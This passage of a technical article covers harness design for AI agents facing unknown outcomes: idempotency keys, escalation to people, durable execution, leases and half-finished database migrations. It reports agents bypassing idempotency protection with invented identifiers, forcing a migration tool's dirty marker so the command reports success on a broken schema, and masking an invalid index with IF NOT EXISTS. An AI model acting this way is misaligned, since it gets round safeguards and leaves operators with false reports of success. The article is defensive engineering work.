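Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose a charge times out at time t₀, and the payment service cannot recognise a repeated request. In world A the charge never runs, and in world B it runs δ seconds after the timeout. Let λ be the time a new charge takes to appear in the service's listings. Take any policy that acts only on what it can observe and always settles the invoice in world A within T seconds of the timeout.

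1. In world A, the policy can settle the invoice only by sending a second charge, so it must do so by t₀ + T.
2. If δ is greater than T + λ, world B looks exactly like world A up to that moment. The first charge hasn't run, and every listing is empty.
3. The policy therefore sends the second charge in world B too. The first charge then goes through as well, and the customer pays 800 euros.

A policy that checks the listings after ten minutes and then charges again will charge twice if the first charge goes through in the eleventh minute. More careful reasoning by the model doesn't help, because at ten minutes a delayed charge looks the same as a failed one.

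The proof no longer applies if the service guarantees that no request will run more than Δ seconds after the timeout. The agent can then wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and check once. If Δ is 90 seconds and the listing lag λ is two minutes, it would wait three and a half minutes. If the charge is still missing at that point, it will never run, and the agent can safely send another.

An idempotency key avoids the wait if the harness sends the same key, such as "invoice-4711-charge", with the first request and every repeat. Li's second proof assumes that the service acts on each key at most once, answers repeats with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Under these assumptions, repeating the request until the service confirms the charge produces exactly one charge. The service won't charge twice for the same key, even if the original request arrives late, and the harness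 keeps sending until the charge is confirmed.

### What keys, waiting and automatic retries achieved

Only two of the eleven LIMBO write functions that needed a key accepted one, so Li reran four of the models in a version where all eleven did. The share of faulted episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of these episodes with no change to their general instructions, because the tool descriptions explained the new option.

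Nearly all the remaining duplicates occurred when the first request had no key. Across the tests with delayed requests, agents repeated a step with its original key 432 times and never created a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first request had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. Adding a key only to the retry can't prevent this. In two cases the agent changed the key for the retry, and both produced a duplicate. The small model in the AppWorld pilot also bypassed its protection by inventing new identifiers. Li recommends that the harness store one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

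Li also tested a harness that held back a repeated request for a fixed time and then checked whether the original had run. The table gives the share of episodes in which every required effect happened exactly once, along with the average simulated duration:

| Method | Request runs after 90 seconds | Request runs after 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
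| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Every tool accepts a key | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |
| Every tool accepts a key, and the harness attaches it | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

When delays were short and predictable, waiting two minutes worked slightly better than keys did in practice. When delays were unpredictable, waiting an hour still failed in 16% of episodes. The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail if some requests take longer.

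Many software libraries automatically retry a failed request several times before they report an error. When Li added this behaviour, the share of episodes in which each effect happened exactly once dropped from 72% to 50%. The library had already repeated the charge by the time the model learned of any problem, so even a careful model could not check first. A harness should turn these retries off for any action that changes something and has no idempotency key.

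The choice of harness made almost no difference to the duplicate rate. Li ran the same models in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and a minimal test harness, and the rates were between 26% and 30%. In another test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell to about zero in all four harnesses once every tool accepted keys.

LIMBO's services are simulated, and its version with keys everywhere assumes that every service handles them correctly. The test also provided a human operator who could see what happened to any failed request and always answered truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. Real support staff may take longer and know less. Li added the tests with keys and long waits after registering the original plan, so they are exploratory, but the zero duplicates in 432 repeats agree with the proof.

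### Can a wrapper or a better prompt replace the key?

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that attaches a key and, after an unclear failure, checks the state of the service and repeats the step only if its effect is missing. They ran one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times in total across two simulated tasks. The first task was to activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message, and the second was to record an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in the first task and from 76% to 20% in the second.

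The comparison overstates the wrapper's advantage, because the plain agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. Li rebuilt the checking part of the wrapper in LIMBO, where it helped the weakest of four models slightly and didn't improve the other three. Strong models already check on their own, and a wrapper that checks too early gets the same empty listing they do.

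A wrapper can even make a model less likely to ask a human for help when that would be the better decision. Li tested a stronger version that also attached keys where possible and told the model that the wrapper would check before any identical retry. With delayed requests and no keys available, the share of episodes in which GPT-6 Sol asked for help fell from 12% to 3%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. A harness should tell the model that the outcome is unknown, without promising that a check will resolve it.

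The key in Mansoor and colleagues' design also has a weakness, because the wrapper computes it from the agent, the action, the action's content and a time window. If a charge request goes out at the end of one window and its retry at the start of the next, the two get different keys. A key stored before the first request doesn't have this problem.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) evaluates the decision to retry separately from its result. A retry is considered justified if the evidence shows that the original request has ended without an effect and can't run later, or if the service guarantees that the key will prevent a second effect. An agent that charges the card again without either assurance has made a bad decision, even if the first charge never ran.

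The test covered 1,728 single decisions on four software tasks, such as creating a release. In one part, the prompt gave the original request's key and explained that the service recognised repeated keys. Some versions also displayed a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the second key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

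In another part of RetryBench, no key was available and the prompt didn't explain how reliable the lookup was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option on the list. RetryBench has four tasks and the researchers chose the wording, so its results can't establish how common such effects are in real use. But there is little reason to let a model choose between keys when the harness can attach the right one.

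RetryBench also measures progress separately from safety, which reveals unfinished operations that a count of duplicates would miss. In a version that labelled the extra key as unrelated, Luna never made an unjustified retry, but it left 18 of 40 operations unresolved even though a safe retry was available.

### What tools declare today

To follow any of this advice, a harness has to know whether a tool accepts keys, whether it has a reliable status lookup and how long a request can remain in the queue. MCP's standard labels for tools provide little of this information. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists four yes-or-no hints and the value a harness should assume if one is missing:

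| Hint | Meaning | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite something | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with systems outside its own server | Yes |

A harness that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as unsafe to repeat. But the hints may be wrong, so the harness should rely on them only when they come from a trusted server.

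Even a correct hint leaves out information needed to handle the invoice safely. "Idempotent" accurately describes the tool that marks the invoice as paid, because doing so twice has the same result as doing it once. But charging the card is safe to repeat only with the same key, which a yes-or-no hint can't express. A tool can list a key among its inputs, but the key has no standard name, so a harness needs tool-specific information to identify it. None of the hints covers status lookups or time limits.

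In Trofimov and Novikov's census of MCP tools, 74.0% of the tools set at least one of the four hints and 61.7% set all four. But one publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45% of the tools, and all of its tools set all four hints. Without Pipeworx, the figures fall to 52.8% and 30.3%, and the most common choice is to set no hints.

The publisher's template also distorts the picture of what the tools do. Across the full census, 39.9% of tools are labeled read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open to outside systems. Without Pipeworx's tools, only 7.3% are. The idempotent label adds nothing for a read-only tool, because repeating a lookup doesn't change anything.

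The researchers read the labels without calling any tools, so some services may handle repeated requests safely without declaring it. A harness still can't rely on undeclared protection. The census also leaves out servers that didn't respond and tools that run only on the user's computer.

### Task handles as a source of status

MCP has a more useful feature for slow operations, which lets a server return a task handle immediately instead of making the agent wait for the result. The handle is an identifier that the harness uses to check progress. In the invoice example, the payment server would accept the charge, return a handle and process the payment afterwards. If the connection then broke, the harness could check the same charge again instead of sending a new one.

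The Model Context Protocol introduced task handles as an experiment in November 2025. Its announcement of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) moved them into a separate extension, which both client and server must support. The extension's specification, *Tasks*, requires the server to store a task before returning its handle, so any handle the client receives refers to a real task. It also advises clients to save the handle so they can still check on the task after a crash.

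But the reply containing the handle can get lost too. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, this moves the unknown outcome to an earlier request without removing it. The harness can't search for the missing handle, because the extension has no function for listing tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that listing was a problem in the earlier design because a server had to avoid revealing one client's tasks to another. The changes announced in July don't include a standard idempotency key, which would let the harness repeat the first request safely.

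Three details of the specification matter for a lock-in:

- The status "completed" can include a tool error, such as a declined card. The harness has to read the result before it marks the invoice as paid.
- The server may delete a task once its stated lifetime has passed. If the harness asks too late, the outcome may be unknown again.
- A request to cancel doesn't oblige the server to stop. The specification allows the client to forget a task as soon as it has sent the request, but the charge may still go through, so the harness should keep asking until the task reaches a final status.

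### A procedure for unknown outcomes

The harness has to prepare before the first request. It creates a key for the charge and saves it in the operation record, together with the invoice number, the amount and the time. If the charge times out, the harness marks the step as unknown and holds back everything that depends on it, including the receipt. It then goes through these steps in order:

1. Query the status. If the service confirms that the charge ran, the harness continues with the invoice. If it confirms that the request ended without a charge and can't run later, the harness can send it again. An empty list of charges doesn't confirm this. If the service reports that the charge is still in progress, the harness keeps asking.
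2. Repeat with the same key. If there is no conclusive status but the service accepts keys, the harness sends the identical request with the stored key until it gets an answer. It has to do this before the service deletes the key, which in RetryBench's example happens after 24 hours.
3. Wait if a limit is known. If the service accepts no key but guarantees a maximum delay, the harness waits for that period plus the listing lag and then checks. It repeats the charge only if the charge is still missing.
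4. Escalate and keep the operation open. If none of these is possible, the harness asks a named person to find out from the payment service what happened, and gives them the operation record. It doesn't charge, refund or mark the invoice as paid in the meantime.

The status query comes first because it changes nothing. Repeating the request with the same idempotency key also avoids a duplicate charge, but it charges the customer if the original request never ran. That would be wrong if the customer had cancelled the order during the timeout.

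Escalation takes somebody's time, but in LIMBO it often prevented duplicates. One of the simulated social networks had no way to list recent posts, so agents couldn't check whether theirs had appeared. The strong models asked the operator for help in 87% of these cases and created a duplicate in 13%. For ordinary write functions with an up-to-date listing and no key, they relied on the listing and created a duplicate in 28% of cases.

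The handover is complete only when the named person accepts the operation. If they don't respond to the alert, the harness should remind them or contact somebody else. This may take hours, and the process that sent the charge may stop before then, so whatever takes over needs the stored key and the time of the first request.

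## Who finishes the operation when the agent crashes?

Suppose the process running the agent crashes while it is settling the 400-euro invoice. Its working memory is gone, and the customer may or may not have paid. Durable execution lets another process finish the job. The harness runs the agent's work as a workflow, a program that saves the result of each completed step in a log outside the process. After a crash, a new process reads the log to find where the first one stopped and continues from there.

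Temporal, Restate and DBOS make software for this. *Events*, from the language model developer Mistral AI, describes the same method in the company's workflow product.

### Replaying a five-step run

In DBOS, which keeps its log in a PostgreSQL database, recovery works as follows:

1. DBOS looks for workflows that started but never finished.
2. It calls the interrupted workflow again from the beginning, with the original inputs. Before each step, it checks the log for a saved result. If it finds one, it passes that result to the workflow and doesn't run the step.
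3. At the first step without a saved result, the workflow starts acting for real again and carries on to the end.

Suppose the invoice run has five steps and the process crashes during step 3. To keep the example short, we have the model reply only once, in step 2, where it requests the three calls that follow.

| Step | Action | Log after the crash | What the new process does |
|---|---|---|---|
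| 1 | Look up the invoice | 400 euros, unpaid | Reads the saved result |
| 2 | Ask the model what to do | Charge the saved card, mark the invoice as paid, email a receipt | Reads the saved reply |
| 3 | Charge the card | No result | Sends the charge |
| 4 | Mark the invoice as paid | No result | Marks it |
| 5 | Email the receipt | No result | Sends it |

DBOS makes one database write per step and two more per workflow, so the whole run needs seven. These writes add little delay for an agent, which usually spends far longer waiting for the model.

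Something still has to detect the crash and start the replay. With a single server, DBOS looks for unfinished workflows only when the application starts, so the invoice stays half settled while the server is down. With several servers, a separate service called Conductor detects when a server's connection closes and, after a grace period, signals another server to take over. If a process dies while running the workflow's code, Temporal waits for a timeout, 10 seconds by default, and then schedules the work again.

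### The gap between an effect and its log entry

The customer may have paid even though the log has no result for step 3. The process may have crashed before it sent the charge, or after the charge went through but before it saved the result. The log looks the same in both cases, and the new process sends the charge either way.

DBOS therefore guarantees only that a step runs at least once and never runs again after its result is logged. It requires developers to write steps that are safe to repeat. For the charge, this means sending the same idempotency key both times. The harness can build the key from the run's identifier and the step number, since neither changes during a replay.

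Writing the log entry first can still leave the operation unfinished. If the harness records the charge as done and then crashes before sending it, the replay skips a charge that never happened. Atomix lost effects this way in its crash test.

If the invoices and the log are in the same database, one transaction can mark the invoice as paid and save the result of step 4. DBOS guarantees that such a transaction commits exactly once. No transaction can include both the log and a charge at an outside payment service.

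### Why the model's replies belong in the log

Replay works only if the workflow is deterministic, meaning it runs the same steps in the same order whenever it gets the same inputs and results. Ordinary business code can usually meet this condition, but a language model can't because it may give a different answer to the same question.

Suppose the harness had not saved the reply in step 2. After the crash, the new process would ask the model again, and the model might split the payment into two charges of 200 euros. If the original charge of 400 euros had gone through, the customer would pay 800 in total. The idempotency key wouldn't prevent this, because the two charges are new requests.

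*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) recommends logging every model output and tool response, so that a replay uses the saved results up to the point of failure. *Durable AI Loops* (Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman, 2025) shows how to do this with Restate by wrapping the model and each tool in a function that saves its result. This takes a few lines of code and works with existing agent software.

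The harness should log each model reply before running any of the tool calls in it. If the process crashes after the model replies but before the reply is logged, the harness can safely ask the model again. The second reply may differ, but this is safe because none of the calls in the first have run.

A replay can still differ from the original run, for example when an agent requests several tool calls at once and they run in a different order. For this reason, Restate doesn't support parallel calls by default, and Ewen and colleagues advise putting them inside a single tool that controls how they run.

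An update to the agent's software causes a similar problem. If the new version checks the customer's address before charging the card, the old log no longer matches the steps. DBOS lets developers either keep the old path in the code for workflows that started on it or restrict recovery to servers with a compatible version. The second option leaves an operation unfinished if no such server is running.

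### Restoring the agent's memory does not restore the world

Many agent systems recover from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state at one moment. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 of them and found that they differ mainly in how much the checkpoint covers:

- LangGraph saves the state of the agent's workflow, such as the conversation, intermediate results and pending tasks.
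- Cline, a coding agent, saves the files in the project. The user can restore the files, the task history or both.
- E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including its files, memory and running programs.

None of these checkpoints covers the customer's bank account. Wu and colleagues describe the situation after recovery as a combination of three parts:

recovered situation = (C, ρ, W)

C is the saved state of everything the checkpoint covers. ρ is the state of the agent's other components, which may have kept running or restarted. W is the state of the outside world at the moment of recovery. The three can come from different points in time.

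Suppose an agent saves its conversation, charges a customer's card, notes the charge in a local file, and then crashes. When the harness restores the saved conversation, that conversation doesn't include the charge, even though the customer has paid and the file records it. If the agent continues from the conversation alone, it charges the card again.

Restoring the whole machine to 10:00 makes the conversation and the file agree, but it also deletes the note, the only local evidence of the payment. The operation record therefore has to be stored outside everything a checkpoint can restore.

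A durable log avoids this problem because it only grows, but its saved results can become outdated. If a colleague reduces the invoice to 350 euros while the agent is down, the replay still returns 400 euros for step 1. After a long interruption, the harness should first check whether the charge ran, then look up the invoice again before it sends anything new.

### Why the newest checkpoint may be the wrong one

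A harness with several checkpoints also has to choose which one to resume from. The newest preserves the most work, but it may also preserve a mistake. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version. The agent makes another edit and saves it as checkpoint B, but B fails a required check. When a tool call then fails, the agent should resume from A.

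Zhang and Liu tested two rules for choosing which checkpoint to restore. One restores the newest checkpoint, and the other restores the newest one that passed its checks. In 20 pairs of runs, a model's latest version of a document lacked something the task required, such as a heading or a citation. In every pair, the first rule restored that incomplete version and the second restored an earlier one that had passed. A model then repaired the restored document, and all 40 runs ended with an acceptable file.

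The choices are unsurprising because the researchers built each case so that the newest checkpoint was the rejected one. The more useful finding is that checking the final document would not have revealed the wrong choice. The model could still fix the text, so the wrong choice did no lasting damage here. But if B had contained a wrong invoice amount and the agent had charged the card before anyone noticed, correcting the file later would not have returned the money.

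Restarting from the beginning avoids the choice but repeats finished work. In another set of scripted runs, Zhang and Liu made an agent fail at step 2, 4 or 8. Restarting took 4, 8 and 16 step attempts in total, while restoring a checkpoint took 3, 5 and 9.

Even a good checkpoint doesn't always make it safe to continue. In some of Zhang and Liu's test cases, the checkpoint was valid but the outcome of an external effect was still unresolved, and their rules required the agent to stop. The software made the right decision in all 36 runs of this test, 24 of which required it to hold back. The researchers supplied both the rules and the facts, so the test shows that software can follow such a policy, but not that it can recognise an unresolved effect by itself.

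### Two failures that need different remedies

An agent can lose contact with a running call or lose its own record of the call. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested a remedy for each: resumable calls, which have a lasting identifier much like an MCP task handle, and durable state, which survives when the process loses its memory.

Wang compared pairs of runs that had the same task, failure and model, and differed only in whether the tool interface included the remedy. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

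| Failure | Remedy | Matched pairs | Recovered with the remedy | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The connection breaks | Resumable call | 72 | All | None |
| The process loses its state | Durable state | 72 | All | None |

This supports treating the two failures separately. An identifier is enough if the call still exists and the agent remembers the identifier. If the crash erased the identifier, the agent needs a copy from somewhere else.

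But a difference of 100 percentage points is weak evidence of how much the remedies would help elsewhere. Wang designed each failure so that the missing feature would matter, and left the agent no other way to recover, however carefully it reasoned. The 95% interval runs from 100 to 100 points because every pair gave the same result, and adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't make the finding more general. The advantage could be much smaller in a real system, where an agent might find the charge in a list of payments, or the stored state might only partly survive.

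Wang similarly warns that the results don't measure how often such failures occur. The recovery tests also ran entirely in simulated environments. Wang used a persistent database to repeat some of the study's other tests, on duplicate and unsafe effects, but not the two recovery tests.

### The agent that was only slow

A process that stops responding may still be alive. Its computer may have frozen for a minute, or its network connection may have failed while it kept working. If another process takes over, both are then handling the same invoice.

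Many systems use a lease to decide which process is in charge. A lease is the right to work on an operation for a limited time, and the process has to renew it before it expires. This prevents a dead process from blocking the operation forever, but it can't stop a slow one from waking up and acting after its time has run out. Suppose leases last 60 seconds:

1. At 12:00:00, worker 1 takes the lease and sends the charge. Its computer freezes before the reply arrives.
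2. At 12:01:00, the lease expires. Worker 2 takes a new one, confirms with the payment service that the charge went through, and marks the invoice as paid.
3. At 12:01:30, worker 1 wakes up. From its point of view the charge has timed out, so it marks the invoice as unpaid.

The last write replaces any earlier one, so the company sends a reminder to a customer who has already paid. Worker 1 could check its lease before writing, but it could still freeze between the check and the write.

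A fencing number lets the database reject the late write. Each new lease comes with a higher number than the last. Worker 1 has number 7 and worker 2 has number 8, and each sends its number with every write. The database stores the highest number it has received for the invoice. When worker 1 tries to write with number 7, the database rejects the write because it has already received 8.

Worker 2 should register its number with the database before it reads the invoice. If worker 1 wakes up before that registration, the highest number is still 7 and the database accepts the write. Any write from worker 1 then either arrives before the registration, so worker 2 sees it when it reads the invoice, or arrives later and fails.

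DBOS's *Concurrent Executions* describes a similar method. Each time a process starts or takes over a workflow, it gets a new random token, which DBOS stores with the workflow. In the same database transaction that saves a result, the process first checks that the stored token is still its own. If it isn't, the process stops and waits for the result from its successor. The tokens don't need to increase, because the log and the current token are in the same database. A separate database that has no record of the current token needs increasing numbers to tell old tokens from new ones.

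The token protects the log but not outside services. A slow process can still charge a card before its attempt to save the result fails because it no longer owns the workflow. An idempotency key can prevent a second charge, but it can't prevent worker 1 from resuming and issuing a refund, because a refund is a different request. Only a fencing check by the payment service would block the refund, and most such services don't offer one.

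A shorter lease reduces how long an operation stays half finished after a crash, but it also leads to more takeovers from processes that are merely slow. The harness should renew the lease in the background so that the agent doesn't lose the operation when the model takes three minutes to respond.

### Who should take over?

The successor can be the same workflow in a new process, fixed recovery code, a fresh agent or a person.

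| Successor | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same workflow | The log is complete and the original plan still makes sense | It repeats the step that was running |
| Fixed recovery code | The operation has to be undone, or a known check will settle what happened | It can't handle a state its developer didn't foresee |
| A fresh agent | The effects are known, but the plan has to change | It misreads the situation or repeats finished work |
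| A person | Nobody can determine the outcome automatically, or the choice is irreversible | It takes time, and the person needs a clear record |

The same workflow is the simplest choice, especially if the model's part is already over. DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* gives the example of a customer service agent that handles refunds. The agent calls one tool, which starts a durable workflow, and the rest is ordinary code. If the refund is large, the workflow emails a manager and waits for approval, perhaps for days. A crash of the agent in the meantime doesn't affect it. (In the published example, the refund only changes the order's status in a database, so it doesn't show how the design would cope with a real payment.)

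A fresh agent is more flexible than a replay of the crashed agent's plan, which is useless if, for example, the agent was rearranging a trip and the hotel has since sold out. Mraz and colleagues propose giving the new agent the partial effects and the old agent's footprint, a record of everything it read and wrote. The writes show what has already changed, and the reads show what the old agent relied on, so the new one can check whether any of it is out of date.

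The record would also have to make up for the reasoning lost in the crash. Mraz and colleagues describe a coding agent that crashes after considering several edits but before writing any. Its replacement has to think the problem through again. If the first agent had left some files half changed, the replacement would have to infer the plan from them.

The experiments on coding agents that interfere with each other's work did not test a handover from a crashed agent to a fresh one. They also leave open when a system should let an agent repair partial effects and when it should roll them back. In the AppWorld recordings, some agents did harm while recovering even though they still had their full context. A fresh agent would have less context, so the harness should let it read everything but block new writes until it has compared the record with the current state of each service.

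### Choosing by the state of the last step

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, provides a good basis for choosing a successor. Agent libOS is software that controls what agents may do on a computer. Before it contacts an outside service, it saves its intention to do so, and afterwards it saves the outcome. A crash can then leave a step in one of three conditions:

| What the record shows | What may have happened outside | What should happen next |
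|---|---|---|
| No saved intention | Nothing | The same workflow runs the step |
| A saved intention, and confirmation that the request never went out | Nothing | Fixed code clears up the preparations, and the workflow can then run the step |
| A saved intention, and a request that may have gone out | The step may have taken effect | Fixed code looks for proof of the outcome, and a person takes over if it finds none |

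The first two columns follow Zhang's design, and the third adds the choice of successor. A harness can tell the second case from the third by saving another entry immediately before it sends the request. If the process dies after saving that entry but before sending the request, the harness errs on the safe side by treating the step as possibly sent, although nothing went out.

In the third case, Agent libOS doesn't resend the request. It may request a receipt from the service if a developer has set up a way to do so. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and an operator may see the run marked as needing attention.

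After the same crash, DBOS would run the step again, which is the better choice if the service still recognises the original idempotency key. Without a key, Agent libOS has the safer default.

The same distinction applies to approvals. If a manager approved one charge and the request never went out, Agent libOS makes the approval available again. If the request may have gone out, it counts the approval as used, and the successor can't use it to make another charge.

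The process that takes over may crash too, for example if a malformed invoice crashes every process that reads it. Zhang and Liu's software limits recovery to three attempts. When an operation reaches such a limit, the harness should stop restarting it and hand it and its record to a named person.

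## How can a migration survive being left midway?

A new process can pick up an interrupted operation, but some operations do harm in the meantime. A half-finished migration can affect everyone who uses an application, not just one customer as a half-settled invoice does. A migration changes the structure, or schema, of a database already in use, for example by adding a table or renaming a column, and often converts the data too.

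Suppose an online shop stores its customers' email addresses in a column named `mail`, and an agent has to rename it to `email`. The shop's code runs on 20 servers. If the agent renames the column first, the code on all 20 queries a column that no longer exists, and customers can't log in. If the agent updates the servers first, the new code queries a column that doesn't exist yet. The database and the servers can't change at the same instant, so neither order is safe to leave half finished, as with the transfer between two accounts.

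### What the database undoes by itself

Some databases can at least prevent a failed script from leaving half its changes behind. PostgreSQL uses its write-ahead log to handle most schema changes like any other change in a transaction. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* demonstrates this with a session that opens a transaction, creates a table, adds a row and rolls back, after which the table doesn't exist. The main exceptions are creating and deleting databases or tablespaces (the storage areas that hold them).

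In the MySQL database, by contrast, a statement that changes the schema first commits any open transaction and in most cases commits again afterward, according to its manual. An agent that types BEGIN before a migration therefore can't rely on ROLLBACK to undo it. When the PostgreSQL wiki's contributors ran their session on MySQL 5.5, an old version, the rollback removed the row but left the empty table.

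Rogoszinski (2025), in *The "dirty secret" of golang-migrate*, gives an example of a script with three changes:

1. It creates a table of products.
2. It creates a table of orders.
3. It adds a rule that every order must refer to an existing product.

The third statement fails on MySQL because the rule refers to product names, and the first statement doesn't require those names to be unique. Both tables remain. Code that uses them would appear to work, but the database would accept orders for products that don't exist.

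Recent versions of MySQL make each schema statement atomic, so a crash during the first statement can't leave half a table. But according to the MySQL 9.5 manual, this doesn't make schema changes part of a larger transaction. The script can still stop after two of its three changes.

The automatic commit can also damage work unrelated to the migration. Suppose an agent withdraws 100 from an account inside a MySQL transaction, notices that the deposits table lacks a column, and adds it. MySQL commits the withdrawal before it adds the column. If the deposit then fails, a rollback can't undo the withdrawal. A harness can prevent this by rejecting schema changes while a transaction is open.

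### An index that exists but doesn't work

PostgreSQL also has an important exception, which is that it can't build an index with the CONCURRENTLY option inside a larger transaction. An index lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. Building one normally blocks all changes to the table until the build finishes, which can take hours on a very large table. The CONCURRENTLY option lets those changes continue during the build.

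PostgreSQL's *CREATE INDEX* manual page describes how PostgreSQL builds an index concurrently. It first registers the index as "invalid" in one transaction. It then scans the table twice, in two more transactions, and waits for older transactions that could interfere. It marks the index as valid only at the end. If the build fails during a scan, the invalid index stays behind.

Cancelling the build has the same result. In tiyukeji's bug report, *BUG #9148*, a user cancelled a build and found an index of size zero. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that this was expected.

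Queries ignore an invalid index, but PostgreSQL may still have to update it whenever the table changes. Fomin (2026), in *The hidden cost of invalid indexes in Postgres (yes, even on Supabase/RDS/Neon)*, adds that the index can make transactions wait for each other's locks. If the build of a unique index fails during the second scan, PostgreSQL continues to enforce the uniqueness rule and can reject new data.

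An agent can mistake this partial state for success. If the harness cancels the build after ten minutes and the agent tries again, it gets an error saying that an index with this name already exists. If the agent then adds IF NOT EXISTS, PostgreSQL finds the name and skips the build. The command runs without an error, but the index is still invalid. shayon's *Stop Relying on IF NOT EXISTS for Concurrent Index Creation in PostgreSQL* warns about this retry. According to the PostgreSQL manual, the existing index may also be nothing like the one the user asked for.

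The recommended repair for an invalid index is to drop it and build it again. A harness should check the index's "valid" flag in the database catalog to decide whether the step is finished, because a successful command shows only that something with the right name exists.

### The dirty marker

Many teams run their scripts with a migration tool, which numbers them and stores the current version in the database. The popular tool golang-migrate also stores a marker called "dirty". The *FAQ* for migrate, the project that golang-migrate grew out of, explains that the tool sets this marker before running a migration. If the migration fails, the marker stays and the tool will not run any others.

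The marker is a lock-in much like Git's record of an open merge. The tool writes it before the first change, so it survives a crash of the tool or the agent. Sourcegraph, a code search product, uses a similar marker, and its *How to troubleshoot a dirty database* confirms that an interruption leaves the schema dirty just as an error does.

In Rogoszinski's example, the marker blocks both obvious reactions. The developer can't rerun the corrected script, and can't run the "down" script that normally reverses a migration. The way out has four steps:

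1. Work out which statements took effect.
2. Delete the two leftover tables by hand.
3. Run the `force` command to set the version back to the previous one and clear the marker.
4. Correct the script and run it again.

The first step is harder than it should be because the marker identifies the migration that failed but not the statement, and the error message gives the position as line 0. Rogoszinski infers from the text of the error that the third statement failed. She works for the makers of Atlas, a competing tool that records progress after each statement and can resume from there. An agent would not have to guess which statement failed if it had an operation record that detailed.

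Her claim that golang-migrate doesn't use transactions by default needs a qualification for PostgreSQL. According to migrate's driver documentation, PostgreSQL runs multiple statements in a transaction if they are sent in one call. The same three-statement failure would then leave no tables behind, but the marker would still be set. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for language model applications, therefore tells its users to check, before clearing the marker, whether a failed migration was partly applied or not applied at all.

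This lock-in can keep an application offline. HashiCorp's *Terraform Enterprise upgrade fails with error Dirty database version 94* describes an upgrade in which the migration failed because the wrong database user owned some tables, and the application didn't start. Keeping the application down may be safer than running it on an unknown schema, but it also puts pressure on whoever is on duty to clear the dirty marker quickly.

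### Why an agent shouldn't hold the override

The `force` command in migrate sets a version without running a migration, according to the tool's command list, so it repairs nothing. Ory's *talos migrate force*, the manual page for a similar command, warns that the command changes the version record without inspecting the schema, and that a wrong version can lead to a state that is hard to recover from.

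An agent might run `force` without deleting the two leftover tables. If it sets the previous version and reruns the corrected script, the first statement fails because the products table already exists, and the tool sets the marker again. If it sets the version of the failed migration instead, the tool treats that migration as complete. The marker disappears and the next migration runs without an error, even though the rule that ties orders to products is still missing.

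An agent that keeps trying until a command succeeds will therefore tend to end up with the worse choice. The tool's error message even encourages this by ending with the advice to fix the database and force a version. Prisma, a database tool vendor, argues that agents readily follow such hints because they aim for a command that reports success, though this is based on observation rather than measurement.

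People look for ways around the marker too. On GitHub, a user of the original migrate project asked for an option to ignore it because automatic deployments kept getting stuck, which is much the same reason drivers disconnected their seat belt devices. The option would have let a script continue on a schema nobody had checked.

A better arrangement lets the agent read the schema and draft a repair, but allows only fixed code to run `force`. Before clearing the marker, this code can build an empty test database, run every migration up to the proposed version, and compare the resulting schema with the live one. It clears the marker if the schemas match; otherwise it leaves the marker in place and sends the comparison to a named person. A migration that PostgreSQL has fully rolled back would pass this check without human help. The comparison covers only the schema, so a migration that also converts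 data needs a separate check of the rows.

### Renaming a column in 10 million rows

A transaction alone doesn't solve the shop's problem with `mail` and `email`. PostgreSQL can rename the column atomically, but the 20 servers aren't part of the transaction. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, warns in its developer documentation that an ordinary rename requires downtime because the application may still be using the old name.

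The usual solution is the expand-and-contract pattern. Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* describes three phases: add the new structure beside the old one, move the code and data over, and remove the old structure once nothing depends on it. Here the agent adds a second column and copies 10 million addresses into it. This is far more work than renaming the column, but no server has to change at the same moment as the database.

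During the move, a trigger keeps the two columns equal. A trigger is code that the database runs automatically when a row changes, and this one copies any new address in either column to the other.

| Phase | What the agent does | Which code works | What happens if the agent vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | Adds an empty `email` column and the trigger | Old | The shop has a column that nobody uses yet |
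| Backfill | Copies the existing addresses in 1,000 batches | Old | Copying stops, and another process can continue it |
| Check | Counts the rows in which the columns differ | Old, and also new if the count is zero | Another process repeats the count |
| Switch-over | Installs the new code on one server after another | Old and new | Some servers run each version, and the trigger keeps their data equal |
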